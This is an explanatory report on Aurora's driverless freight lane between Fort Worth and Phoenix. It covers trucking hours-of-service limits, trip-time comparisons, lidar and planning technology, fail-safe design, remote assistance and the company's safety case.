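# Aurora's driverless trucks on the 1,000-mile Fort Worth–Phoenix route

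## The route and the legal limits on human driving

On February 11, 2026, the self-driving truck company Aurora announced that its trucks could haul freight without a driver between Fort Worth, Texas, and Phoenix, Arizona, roughly 1,000 miles apart. The trip takes about 15 hours, and US law lets one person drive a truck for only 11 hours before a long rest. Aurora's release (2026) presented the company as the first to haul freight autonomously on a route so far beyond that limit. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reported that an observer with no driving duty would ride along for the time being, and that company policy gave observers breaks for lunch and the toilet. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported the July rollout of the trucks that Aurora meant to run with nobody aboard.

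Aurora Innovation is a publicly traded company based in Pittsburgh. Chris Urmson, a former technology chief of Google's self-driving car project, founded it with two partners in 2017. Its product, the Aurora Driver, is a set of sensors, computers and software that makes a heavy truck self-driving. Aurora uses these trucks to carry freight for trucking firms like Hirschbach Motor Lines, an early customer on the Phoenix route.

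### From Fort Worth to Phoenix

Truckers call a regular freight route between two places a lane. This one has two legs, which meet at El Paso. The eastern leg is about 600 miles long, according to Truck Driver News' *New Driverless Trucking Lane Opens from Fort Worth to El Paso, Texas*. It follows Interstate 20 through the oil country around Midland and Odessa, then Interstate 10 to El Paso. The western leg stays on I-10 through Las Cruces, Deming and Lordsburg in southern New Mexico, then past Tucson to Phoenix. It adds a little over 400 miles, and Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists the whole lane as "1,000+" miles. Aurora (2025) had announced the opening of its Phoenix terminal the summer before, along with its second-quarter results.

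Nearly all of the route is interstate highway, with ordinary streets only at the ends. That makes the driving easier in some ways. An interstate has no cross traffic, and Aurora (2025) expected its trucks to meet very few pedestrians because they would stay mostly on such roads. The trucks drive at high speed for hours at a time and do little of the city driving that a delivery truck does.

El Paso is also about as far as one driver can get from Fort Worth in a day, so Phoenix is out of reach. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking described the Fort Worth–El Paso leg as a 10-hour haul and reported Aurora's remark that carriers struggle to complete it in a single day.

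### Level 4, and who sits in the cab

The standards body SAE International publishes a scale that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Aurora describes its system as Level 4. A Level 4 system can drive only under defined conditions. Within them, it does all of the driving and, if something goes wrong, brings the vehicle to a safe stop without human help, for example by pulling onto the shoulder. A Level 5 system would not be limited to those conditions and could drive anywhere a person could.

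Those conditions make up the operating domain (Aurora calls it the "operational design domain"), which is the set of roads, weather, times of day and speeds in which the system may drive itself. In March 2025 Aurora listed the domain it expected to have by the end of that year. It covered public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, by day and night, at up to 75 miles per hour, in rain and heavy wind and through work zones with cones and barriers. Aurora adds a lane or a type of weather to the domain after what it calls validation, its own process of tests and review. The February announcement meant that Aurora had validated the lane, judging the trucks able to drive it, and was not a count of trips they had made.

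On a driverless run, the Aurora Driver does all the driving and nobody aboard is responsible for taking over, though an observer may be present. In May 2025 PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because of prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora announced the change in *Updating our driverless operations*, saying that this observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that its system remained responsible for everything, including pulling over. Insurance Journal reported in *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) that the person would be able to intervene if needed. Both descriptions can be true, because an observer holds a commercial license and sits within reach of the wheel but has no duty to take over.

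A safety operator is a licensed driver who supervises the system and, unlike an observer, must take over when it fails. Aurora uses safety operators on routes it has not yet validated, which in February 2026 included a run between Dallas and Laredo carrying berries for Driscoll's. Safety operators and observers look the same from outside the truck, since both are licensed truckers in the driver's seat while the truck steers itself. But the distinction affects whether the legal limits on driving time apply to that person, and it determines which miles Aurora counts as driverless. By the end of January 2026, the company had logged more than 4.5 million commercial miles, but only a little over 250,000 of them were driverless. Most of the rest were driven under safety operators.

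### How long one person may drive

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, sets the hours-of-service rules. The main limits for freight drivers are in section 395.3 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Drivers may not exceed these limits, and carriers may not "permit or require" them to do so (FMCSA, 2021). The rules don't limit how long the truck itself may run, so a rested driver may take over from a tired one.

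A driver who comes on duty at 6 a.m., after the required 10 consecutive hours off, may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window that closes at 8 p.m. The driver may not drive after that until another 10 hours off duty have passed. After 8 hours of driving without a break, the driver must do something else for at least 30 consecutive minutes, such as napping or fueling the truck. Off-duty time, such as a nap or a long lunch, does not normally extend the 14-hour window, according to FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*.

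A driver also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 days or, if the carrier operates every day of the week, after 70 hours in 8 days. On-duty hours include all work, such as loading, as well as driving. A rest of 34 consecutive hours resets the count to zero.

A driver whose truck has a sleeper berth, a bunk behind the seats, may split the 10 hours of rest in two. One part must be at least 7 consecutive hours in the berth, the other must be at least 2 hours, and the two must total at least 10. Rest split this way stops the 14-hour clock. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) reduced the minimum for the longer part from 8 hours to 7. The split helps a driver who wants to sleep through rush hour.

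The extra time allowed for bad conditions is not enough to reach Phoenix either. Under eCFR's *Scope of rules in this part*, a driver who meets adverse driving conditions, and so cannot safely finish the run in time, may drive for up to two more hours. That makes 13 hours, two fewer than the trip normally takes, and the trip would presumably take longer in such conditions.

The limits exist because tired drivers are more likely to crash, and a loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 40 tons. The federal government has limited truckers' hours for decades, and the Interstate Commerce Commission enforced the rules until 1995, according to a National Academies report on driver fatigue. Inspectors cannot measure how well a driver slept, so the rules limit hours instead. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2011) tried to regulate sleep more directly by requiring the 34-hour restart to include two periods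 between 1 and 5 a.m. The current rules no longer include that requirement.

Drivers on these roads work close to the legal limit. Tim Bickler, who has been a trucker for 13 years and hauls between Texas and California, drives roughly 10.5 hours a day, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless semi-trucks begin 1,000-mile runs between Phoenix and Texas*. The limit is meant to prevent fatigue, which does not affect the Aurora Driver, though its truck still needs diesel and new tires.

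### Fifteen hours against twenty-five

A truck that covers 1,000 miles in 15 hours averages about 67 miles per hour. At the same speed, a solo driver who left Fort Worth at 6 a.m. after a full rest would cover 533 miles by 2 p.m., take the 30-minute break, and drive for three more hours. By 5:30 p.m. the driver would have used up the 11 hours of driving time and traveled about 733 miles, to the New Mexico desert somewhere west of Deming. After stopping there for 10 hours, the driver would set off again at 3:30 a.m. and cover the last 267 miles in four hours. The truck would reach Phoenix at 7:30 a.m. Texas time, 25.5 hours after it left.

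A driverless truck that made no stops would have arrived at 9 p.m. the day before, cutting the 25.5-hour trip by 10.5 hours, or 41 percent.

Aurora's "nearly in half" is a fair, if generous, description of this saving. A driver who plans well can do slightly better than 25.5 hours by taking the long rest after 8 hours of driving instead of 11. Neither stretch then exceeds 8 hours, so the 30-minute break is unnecessary and the trip takes 25 hours. A driver who loses the rest of the first day's 14-hour window to fueling and waiting takes 28 hours, which makes the saving 46 percent. The solo trip would have to take 30 hours for the saving to reach half, as Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025) had suggested it might. TechSpot misstated the comparison when it described 15 hours as "about half the time a human operator could legally drive", because a driver must take the long rest after at most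 11 hours of driving.

The 15-hour trip time is probably the least reliable figure in the calculation. Aurora wrote "at least 15 hours" in August 2025. That requires an average of 67 miles per hour, which leaves little room for work zones or for traffic around El Paso and Tucson. Aurora's trucks could not have averaged 67 under the 65 mph cap they had on public highways when Trucking Dive reported on the company's track tests in 2024, but they can under the later ceiling of 75. Still, a 10-hour haul to El Paso implies 60 miles per hour, and at that pace the whole trip takes 16.7 hours without a stop. A solo driver would also take longer at that pace, so the driverless truck's time saving shrinks only a little, to 39 percent.

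Aurora put the range of its trucks at roughly 1,000 miles on one tank, and planned at first to run only trips that a single tank would cover. This route uses all of that range. If the truck has to stop for diesel, the stop reduces its time advantage, whereas a human driver can refuel during the legally required 30-minute break. The comparison also leaves out the inspection before departure, roadside inspections, and loading and unloading. A truck that arrives at 9 p.m. gains nothing if the customer's dock opens at 7 the next morning. These factors don't eliminate a ten-hour lead, but the 41 percent figure covers only time on the road, and shippers care about when the goods arrive.

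All of these comparisons assume one driver. Trucking companies have long used team drivers, two people who take turns to keep the truck moving, and a team can legally make this trip in about the same time as the Aurora Driver. One drives the first 8 hours while the other rests in the berth, and then the second drives the remaining 7. Both stay well under the 11-hour driving limit, and neither needs the 30-minute break. The second driver must stay off duty until the swap, because a 14-hour window that opened at departure would close an hour before the truck reached Phoenix.

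| | At 67 mph | At 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Solo driver | 25.5 hours | 27.2 hours |
| Team drivers | about 15 hours | about 16.7 hours |
| Driverless truck, no stops | 15 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Saving over solo driver | 41% | 39% |

A nonstop run to Phoenix exceeds what the law allows one driver, but it is not new for trucks, because a second driver can take the wheel. Dnistran was among the few to mention this, in *Aurora’s Driverless Trucks Can Now Run Longer Than Humans Drivers*. Aurora did not hide it in its release, which made the comparison with "traditional single-driver fleets".

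A team could turn around in Phoenix and start back almost immediately. Federal regulations (eCFR) count 7 hours in the berth plus up to 3 in the passenger seat of the moving truck as a full 10-hour rest, so the first driver could legally drive again about three hours into the return trip. The second driver would have four hours of driving left to cover that gap. The 70-hour weekly limit eventually stops a team, because two people who keep a truck moving almost around the clock each work about 12 hours a day and reach the limit on the sixth day. The truck must then wait until at least one of them can legally drive again, unless the carrier has fresh drivers. On a single trip to Phoenix, a driverless truck's only advantage over a team is that the carrier doesn't have to pay two drivers.

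## How Aurora built a truck that drives itself, 2017 to early 2025

Urmson founded Aurora with Sterling Anderson, a former head of Tesla's Autopilot program, and Drew Bagnell, who had led Uber's autonomy and perception team. Korosec (2017) introduced the three to Fortune's readers in April 2017, in *Aurora Is The Secretive Startup From the Best Minds in Self-Driving Cars*. The company started with cars. Volkswagen and Hyundai signed on as partners, and Urmson talked of driverless rides through cities. By late 2019 Aurora had shifted its emphasis to freight. It expected trucks to reach public roads in large numbers sooner than cars, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Trucks Move Past Cars on the Road to Autonomy*.

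Interstates are simpler to drive than city streets, but a loaded truck needs hundreds of feet to stop, so its sensors must reach much farther than a city taxi's. In 2019 Aurora bought Blackmore, a Montana company that made long-range laser sensors. In 2020 it agreed to take over Uber's self-driving unit, and in 2021 the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo agreed to develop driverless trucks with Aurora.

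### Supervised hauls and missed dates

In March 2022, Aurora's trucks began weekly runs for FedEx between Fort Worth and El Paso, with safety operators aboard (FedEx, 2022). Werner, another large carrier, joined in April. Aurora described the lane as the middle leg of Werner's busy Atlanta–Los Angeles corridor. CCJ's *Aurora, Werner go autonomous between Fort Worth and El Paso* put the drive at about nine hours, an hour less than Heavy Duty Trucking later reported.

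Sometimes a colleague rode with the safety operator and monitored the system's detections on a laptop, according to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). After a takeover, engineers could replay the moment in simulation to find out what the software would have done on its own. This was useful because a careful operator often steps in before anyone can tell whether the system was about to make a mistake. Aurora completed more than 10,000 supervised hauls and 3 million miles over four years, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*.

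In October 2021, Aurora planned to launch its driverless trucking business in late 2023 and a ride-hailing business a year later. In August 2022, it postponed the truck launch to late 2024, according to WITF's *Pennsylvania-based Aurora delays launch of self-driving trucking, citing supply shortages* (2022). Urmson blamed supply constraints, and Supply Chain Dive attributed the delay to trouble securing suppliers for the truck hardware. In October 2024, Aurora postponed the launch again, to April 2025.

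Driving problems caused that last delay. Urmson told investors that the main remaining obstacles were "some elements of surface street driving" and some kinds of highway construction, according to ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April*. The 2022 explanation therefore looks incomplete. If the software still had trouble with construction zones in late 2024, it was presumably not ready in late 2023 either, and a truck delivered on time would still have needed a safety operator.

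Transport Topics (2024) reported that Urmson also expected driverless runs from Fort Worth to Phoenix later in 2025. That date slipped into 2026. In February 2025, Aurora (2025) still described every delivery as supervised.

### Earlier self-driving trucks

Several companies had put self-driving trucks on American highways years before. Otto, a San Francisco startup that Uber had just bought, sent a truckload of Budweiser about 120 miles down Interstate 25 in Colorado in October 2016. A driver was aboard but spent the highway stretch in the sleeper berth. Uber stopped developing self-driving trucks in 2018 and handed the rest of its self-driving work to Aurora two years later.

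Plus, a California company, made a much longer trip in late 2019, when its truck carried butter some 2,800 miles from Tulare, California, to Quakertown, Pennsylvania, in under three days. That is nearly three times the distance from Fort Worth to Phoenix, but a safety driver and an engineer rode along the whole way. Plus survived by supplying its software to truck makers.

In December 2021 a TuSimple truck with nobody aboard drove about 80 miles at night from Tucson to the Phoenix area on I-10, which Aurora's trucks would later use. Police and company vehicles monitored it from the road. In April 2022 another TuSimple truck, this one with a safety driver, swerved into a concrete barrier on I-10 near Tucson. Boardroom fights and federal investigations followed. TuSimple wound down its US business at the end of 2023 and turned to animation and video games under the name CreateAI.

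Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, hauled freight in Texas for J.B. Hunt and others, always with specialists in the cab. It set trucking aside in July 2023 to focus on robotaxis.

Both the distance and the empty cab had precedents when Aurora announced its Phoenix lane, but none of the four had turned a demonstration into a regular driverless service for paying customers on public highways.

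### Twelve seconds at 65 miles per hour

Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes how one of the company's trucks detected a burned-out trailer partly blocking a highway lane outside El Paso and drove around it. To do this safely, a heavy truck must detect the obstacle early. Transport Topics reported that the sensors on Aurora's trucks have a range of more than 400 yards, even in low light.

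At 65 miles per hour a truck covers 95.3 feet per second. The warning time for a stationary object 400 yards (1,200 feet) ahead is therefore

1,200 ft ÷ 95.3 ft/s ≈ 12.6 seconds.

A truck at highway speed can need up to two football fields to stop, according to FMCSA's *Our Roads, Our Safety Talking Points* (2021). The agency's *Long Stopping Distances* (2016) gives almost the same distance for a fully loaded truck in good conditions. Two football fields are 600 feet without the end zones, so the truck could hold its speed for another 600 feet, or 6.3 seconds, and still stop short of the trailer.

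The official distance of two football fields is cautious. In federal brake tests, most loaded tractors must stop within 250 feet from 60 miles per hour, which works out to a little under 300 feet from 65. The extra distance presumably allows for a driver's reaction time and for brakes in worse condition than those on a test track.

Ordinary lidar leaves the truck almost no margin, which is the best argument for Aurora's purchase of Blackmore. Aurora's *FirstLight Lidar* (2023) put the range of conventional sensors at a couple of hundred meters. If the truck detects an obstacle at 200 meters (656 feet), it has 56 feet, or about 0.6 seconds, before it must begin to stop.

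Higher speed also reduces the margin. At 75 miles per hour the truck covers the 400 yards in 10.9 seconds, and its stopping distance grows by as much as a third, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. The margin falls to about 3.6 seconds. In its safety report, Aurora set the cruising speed at 65 and reserved speeds up to 75 for maneuvers such as merging and overtaking. The cruising speed is just below the 67 miles per hour needed to reach Phoenix in 15 hours.

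None of this helps if the trailer is behind a crest, a bend or another truck, because the sensors need a clear line of sight. They often don't have one on a busy interstate.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

The Aurora Driver has more than two dozen sensors (cameras, radars and lidars) with overlapping fields of view. Cameras supply color and fine detail, so the system relies on them to tell a red light from a green one or to read a sign. They depend on visible light, so they work less well when the sun is low or the road is dark. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the reflections. It picks out less detail than a camera but works well in rain and fog.

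Lidar measures distance with laser light, much as radar does with radio waves, and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A conventional lidar emits short pulses and times the echo. If the echo returns after a time t, the object is at a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light. To calculate the object's speed, the software has to compare its position in two successive measurements, and small errors in position become large errors in speed. If two measurements a tenth of a second apart are each off by 10 centimeters in opposite directions, the calculated speed is wrong by 2 meters per second, or about 4.5 miles per hour.

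Aurora uses conventional lidar at short and medium range. At long range it uses FirstLight, which grew out of Blackmore's work and measures distance and speed at the same time. FirstLight is a frequency-modulated continuous-wave lidar, meaning its laser shines continuously while the light's frequency sweeps up and down.

The speed measurement rests on the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren. Light that bounces off an approaching object comes back at a slightly higher frequency. The shift is

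f_D = 2v / λ,

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing and λ is the wavelength of the light. The 2 is there because the motion affects the light both on the way out and on the way back. FirstLight works at about 1,550 nanometers, Driving Vision News reported. A truck that approaches a stationary trailer at 65 miles per hour (29.1 meters per second) therefore gets its light back 37.5 megahertz higher.

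That is a change of about one part in five million, since the light oscillates about 193 trillion times per second. No detector can count oscillations that fast, so the sensor uses a method called coherent detection, which mixes the returning light with light from its own laser. The two interfere to produce a much slower beat that ordinary electronics can count, much as two guitar strings slightly out of tune with each other produce an audible throb.

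The distance comes from the sweep. Suppose the laser's frequency rises by S hertz every second. An echo from an object at distance R arrives 2R/c seconds after the light left, and by then the laser has moved on to a higher frequency. For a stationary sensor and object, the beat would be

f_R = 2SR / c.

When the gap is closing, the beat depends on both distance and speed, so one measurement cannot separate them. The textbook solution is to sweep the frequency up and then down. The Doppler shift lowers the beat on the upward sweep and raises it on the downward one:

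f_up = f_R − f_D
f_down = f_R + f_D

Half the sum of the two beats gives the distance, and half the difference gives the speed. With a sweep of 1 gigahertz in 10 microseconds (an illustrative figure, not Aurora's setting), f_R is 244 megahertz for the trailer 400 yards ahead, and the sensor would measure beats of 206.5 and 281.5 megahertz. It can calculate both the 400 yards and the 65 miles per hour from those two beats.

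The Doppler measurement takes a few microseconds and gives a speed for each point in the cloud, according to LIDAR Magazine's *Blackmore Leads the Way with FM Lidar for AV Applications* (2019). The software can then tell almost at once that an object in the lane ahead is stationary, because the gap is closing at exactly the truck's own speed. Mixing also lets the sensor largely ignore sunlight and other vehicles' lidars, because their light does not match the outgoing beam.

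The lidar measures only the part of an object's speed that is directly toward or away from the sensor. Benko, Kadlec and colleagues, who worked on the sensor at Aurora, call this "radial velocity" in *FMCW lidar for autonomous vehicles* (2021). A deer crossing the road at a right angle produces almost no Doppler shift, so the software still has to work out sideways motion from successive positions, as it would with ordinary lidar.

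Aurora says that FirstLight has a range of more than 450 meters and detects objects nearly nine seconds earlier than conventional lidar at highway speeds. Those figures are consistent, since a truck traveling at 65 miles per hour takes 8.6 seconds to cover the extra 250 meters. But the range is Aurora's own figure, and any lidar's range depends on the target, because a black tire returns far less light than a white trailer does.

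Dust and fog shorten the sensors' range too, which matters on a route through the deserts of West Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Aurora described dust storms that cut visibility to near zero within seconds. When that happens, the system relies more on radar and slows the truck so it can still stop within the distance its sensors cover. If conditions get bad enough, the truck leaves the highway or pulls onto the shoulder. Nozzles clean the lenses with air and washer fluid, and a truck whose sensors stay dirty also pulls over.

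### From the sensors to the steering

The software has to know where the truck is before it can account for the trailer. GPS is not accurate enough to place a truck within its lane at all times, so the Aurora Driver compares what its sensors detect with a stored map, the Aurora Atlas. Aurora's *The Atlas* (2019) described two layers. The first is a simplified 3D model of buildings, plants and other stationary objects. The second contains the lanes, signs and traffic lights that staff draw on top. The system matches the first layer with live sensor data to work out the truck's position and the direction it is facing.

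The Atlas also includes stop signs that parked cars may hide from the truck, and it lets the software prepare for an exit long before the truck reaches it. Aurora divides the map into small pieces, each about a city block in the 2019 design, and keeps positions accurate within and between neighboring pieces instead of fitting everything into one global grid. This avoids distorting one stretch of road to line it up with another a hundred miles away, and staff can correct a single piece when a sign changes. Aurora later automated much more of the map-making.

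The truck relies on its perception software to detect things a map can't show, such as a burned-out trailer. This software turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Its main layer detects familiar categories such as cars, motorcycles and pedestrians. For each object, a neural network uses a small crop of the surrounding lidar, radar and camera data to keep correcting the estimate of the object's position and speed.

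A second layer, which Aurora calls the Remainder Explainer, handles whatever the first could not classify. It treats any leftover cluster of sensor returns as a possible physical object and gives it an avoidance score based on factors such as its size, motion and likely material. A cinder block should score high and a plastic bag low. This layer detected the trailer near El Paso, although the system's training had included nothing like it. Scoring matters as much as detection, because a truck that braked hard for every tumbleweed would endanger the traffic behind it.

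Then the software must predict what everyone else will do. Aurora interleaves this forecasting with its planning, because each affects the other. If the truck signals a lane change to get around the trailer, the driver alongside may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap. In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024) used this kind of lane change to argue that no set of logical statements can capture good driving. Whether a small gap is big enough depends on whether a driver who slows slightly means to let the truck in.

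*AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) described how the software chooses the truck's next move. It proposes many paths that the truck could physically drive, scores them, and begins to follow the best one. It repeats this process many times per second with new sensor data. For the trailer, the proposals might include braking in the lane, moving over at once, or waiting for a car to pass before moving over.

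Most of the scoring comes from examples. Engineers record expert drivers and train a scoring function r so that the paths the experts took come out as the most probable. In the standard mathematical form, the probability of a path is

P(path) = e^r(path) / (the sum of e^r over all the proposed paths).

A path that scores one point higher than another is then about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers call the general method maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They infer what the machine should value from what people do, rather than specifying it themselves. Where human examples are missing or uninformative, staff can label which of two responses is better. AI companies also use this technique to train chatbots.

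Once the software has chosen a path, the control system steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. When the truck changes lanes, for example, the sensors measure the result as it moves.

### What "Verifiable AI" verifies

A system that only copied people would also copy their faults, such as rolling through stop signs. It would also have few examples to copy when a car came the wrong way down an interstate. Aurora therefore writes some rules directly into the software, such as stopping at red lights and staying on the roadway, and calls them invariants. The system learns the behavior that the rules don't specify. Aurora calls this combination of learned driving and fixed rules "Verifiable AI".

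The main alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. In *AI Transparency*, Bagnell (2024) wrote that Aurora had built and tested such systems. He compared the two approaches using the example of a truck that fails to move at a green light. Aurora's engineers can check whether the system missed the light, misread its color, expected another car to run a red or made a bad decision. With a pure end-to-end network, he wrote, they can only gather more data, retrain it and hope the problem goes away.

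He also claimed that checking the parts separately takes exponentially less data. For example, if a traffic light can appear in 100 ways and the surrounding traffic in 1,000, testing each part separately takes 1,100 cases, while testing every combination takes 100,000. But the saving is real only if the parts don't cause problems for one another, and sometimes they do. Aurora acknowledged in 2026 that a small shift in the estimated position of a distant object can change which side the truck passes it on. The company tests the whole chain for that reason.

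The case for end-to-end learning is stronger than Aurora's comparison suggests. In a system built from separate parts, engineers choose what information one part passes to the next, and anything they leave out, such as a subtle cue in how a car is drifting, may be lost. Urmson himself accepted that systems built on data tend to beat hand-engineered ones as computing becomes more plentiful. But he expected end-to-end developers to add rules later, creating a patchwork that would become impossible to maintain.

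The rules also depend on what the learned part of the system recognizes. If it doesn't recognize a light as red, the truck can drive through the intersection while still following its rule to stop at red lights. Bagnell conceded that engineers cannot fully trace how a statistical model reaches its output. It is fair to call the system "verifiable" because people can inspect its parts and test its rules, but this doesn't prove that the truck drives safely.

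### When something breaks

If the power steering fails in an ordinary truck, a strong driver can still steer to the shoulder. A driverless truck needs built-in backups, and Aurora's safety report listed duplicate systems for steering, braking, power, energy storage, communication and computing.

Duplication helps a great deal if the two copies fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a trip. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a shared software bug, that chance rises to about 1 in a million. This is why it matters that Aurora describes the fallback as a specialized secondary computer, intended to have few weak points in common with the main one.

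Aurora's Fault Management System software continuously monitors the truck's health and matches each failure with a response that engineers chose in advance. If the truck can't continue safely, it looks for a place to stop out of traffic. Aurora prefers frontage roads just off the highway to the shoulder of a busy interstate. If the truck recovers on the way there, it continues its trip.

When part of the system fails, stopping the truck where it is would often be the worst response. A truck that loses a sensor in a construction zone with barriers on both sides must keep driving, using its remaining sensors, until it finds an open shoulder. Aurora tests this in simulation by switching off sensors or a whole computer. If the main computer fails entirely on the road, the backup takes control and drives the truck to a place where it can pull off.

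### What remote staff can do

Aurora staffs a command center whenever its trucks are on the road, because some problems need human judgment even when nothing has broken. Its remote specialists can look at a truck's sensor feeds and suggest how to handle situations such as an unusual road closure. They can also talk to police. If a truck stops for a fault, they can clear it to resume its trip once the problem is solved.

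Aurora's remote specialists can't drive the truck, as Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked self-driving companies about their remote workers. The Aurora Driver does not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, and it follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If no one answers a request, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. This is the right design for a long desert route, where a good connection isn't guaranteed, but it also means the specialists can't help in the last few seconds before a crash.

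The specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks, in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. They need an ordinary driver's license and a clean record, but not a trucker's license. Some are former safety operators.

### The numbers Aurora keeps to itself

Aurora has published the types of sensors its trucks use, the general design of the software, the conditions in which the trucks may drive and the framework of its safety case, which is the structured argument that the trucks are safe enough. It has published much less about how well the parts work. Its safety report lists reaction times and system faults among the things Aurora may measure, but gives no figures for either. The report also doesn't describe the design of the backup brakes and steering or how often the trucks have needed them.

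Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because details of the backup systems could help a competitor and details of the communication links could help an attacker. It is harder to see how a rival would benefit from knowing how often a truck needs help. Markey asked for that frequency, the time a specialist takes to respond, and the number of trucks each specialist oversees. Interiano wrote that the frequency "varies", gave no figure for the other two, and offered a private briefing on the details. May Mobility, another company that received the questions, also declined to say how often its vehicles need help, but it put the delay on its connection at 100 to 140 milliseconds.

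Even if no one can steer the trucks remotely, it matters for safety and cost whether they need advice once on the way to Phoenix or every 50 miles. Markey also asked about any crashes or near misses in which remote advice had played a part. Interiano repeated that the specialists do not operate the trucks, but did not say whether any such events had occurred.

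## The first driverless hauls and the extension west, April 2025 to January 2026

On April 27, 2025, one of Aurora's trucks began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Aurora itself decided to run the truck without a driver. Its engineers gathered the evidence, and its executives judged whether it was good enough. The company later repeated the process on a smaller scale for night driving, El Paso and finally Phoenix.

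### From one claim to 460

Nuclear plants, railways and makers of medical devices used safety cases long before Aurora did. Aurora's starts from the claim that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". That claim is too broad to test directly, and Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* describes how the company divides it into five principles. Each principle is broken into narrower claims until a test result or document can support each one. Nat Beuse, then Aurora's chief safety officer, put the total at 460 claims in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk at MIT (Beuse, 2024).

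| Principle | What Aurora has to show | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The truck is acceptably safe when everything works | 239 |
| Fail-safe | The truck is acceptably safe when something breaks | 45 |
| Continuously improving | Aurora finds, evaluates and fixes safety problems | 57 |
| Resilient | The truck is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and in unavoidable events | 79 |
| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy | 40 |

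About half of the claims concern ordinary driving, and roughly a fifth concern the company more than the truck. One of the claims about the company, G3.1, is that staff monitor safety by measuring certain warning signs, such as hard braking. A single hard stop may be good driving, but Aurora is supposed to investigate if its trucks start braking hard more often. An audit of whether staff do this could serve as evidence for the claim, while a claim that the truck responds correctly to an ambulance would need test results.

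Aurora selects the claims in each safety case to fit how its trucks will be used. The case for supervised hauls includes claims about how the company hires and trains safety operators. For driverless hauls, Aurora replaces these with claims about operating without a person. Each case covers only one operating domain. The case Aurora completed in April 2025 covered daytime driving in clear weather between Dallas and Houston.

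Aurora tracked its progress toward that case with a weighted score, the Autonomy Readiness Measure. The score was 93 percent in mid-January 2024, according to Beuse, and reached 100 percent in April 2025, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

Aurora can reach a score of 100 percent even if the truck fails some tests. When the truck meets a requirement, staff add the result to the evidence and close the claim. When it fails, Aurora identifies the risk and then resolves, reduces or accepts it. Accepting some risk is normal in safety engineering, and the term "acceptably safe" allows for it. But Aurora has published only the top four levels of its framework, so outsiders cannot tell which risks it accepted.

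### Nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests

In May 2025 Urmson wrote that the evidence in the safety case included testing that covered "nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests". He gave no breakdown, but Aurora's safety report explains where requirements and tests come from, which gives some idea of what the totals mean.

The requirements come from an analysis of hazards. Engineers work out how the truck could cause harm, either because a part fails or because the system misjudges a situation while everything works, and they write requirements to prevent it. Some dangers they handle by staying away from them. Aurora knew that its system was not designed for ice, for instance, so it kept the trucks off icy roads. The harder problem is a danger that nobody has thought of. Aurora's example is a truck carrying a windmill blade, which a self-driving system might track badly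 if its developers had never imagined so long a load. (Aurora's trucks had already met one.)

Most testing takes place in simulation. In a perception test, staff label a piece of debris in recorded sensor data and check whether a new version of the software still finds it. Other tests compare the software's plan with what an expert driver did in the same place, such as the moment the driver began a right turn. For events too rare or dangerous to record, engineers build an artificial scene, often from a federal list of the ways vehicles crash.

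Engineers can create many tests from one simulated scene. Beuse showed a simulation of a vehicle stopped in the truck's lane, with a red box marking the minimum the Aurora Driver had to do and a blue truck showing what it did. Engineers then moved the stopped vehicle, put cones on one or both sides, added traffic and curved the road. With ten positions, four cone arrangements, five traffic patterns and five curves (illustrative numbers, not Aurora's), one scene would produce 1,000 tests.

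The 2.7 million tests average about 270 per requirement, so the total reflects how thoroughly Aurora varied its scenes more than how many different dangers it considered. Later figures fit this reading, since the number of tests grew by two-thirds while the number of requirements hardly changed. By January 2026 the system had passed 4.5 million tests and met "more than 10,000 requirements", according to Amazon's *AUMOVIO and AWS Join Forces to Transform Autonomous Driving Development*.

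Aurora's trucks almost never encounter a person lying on the highway, so the company used test tracks to record people lying parallel to the lane, across it and diagonally. Urmson told investors in Aurora's *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that handling this situation was one of the last abilities the company completed before the launch.

Aurora also recreated fatal crashes that involved human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 cases, the Aurora Driver could have been driving the vehicle that set off the crash, and Aurora concluded that it would have prevented all 29. That is encouraging, since better driving by the truck should help most in these crashes. But the result leaves out crashes that another vehicle set off. It also can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, because humans were driving the trucks.

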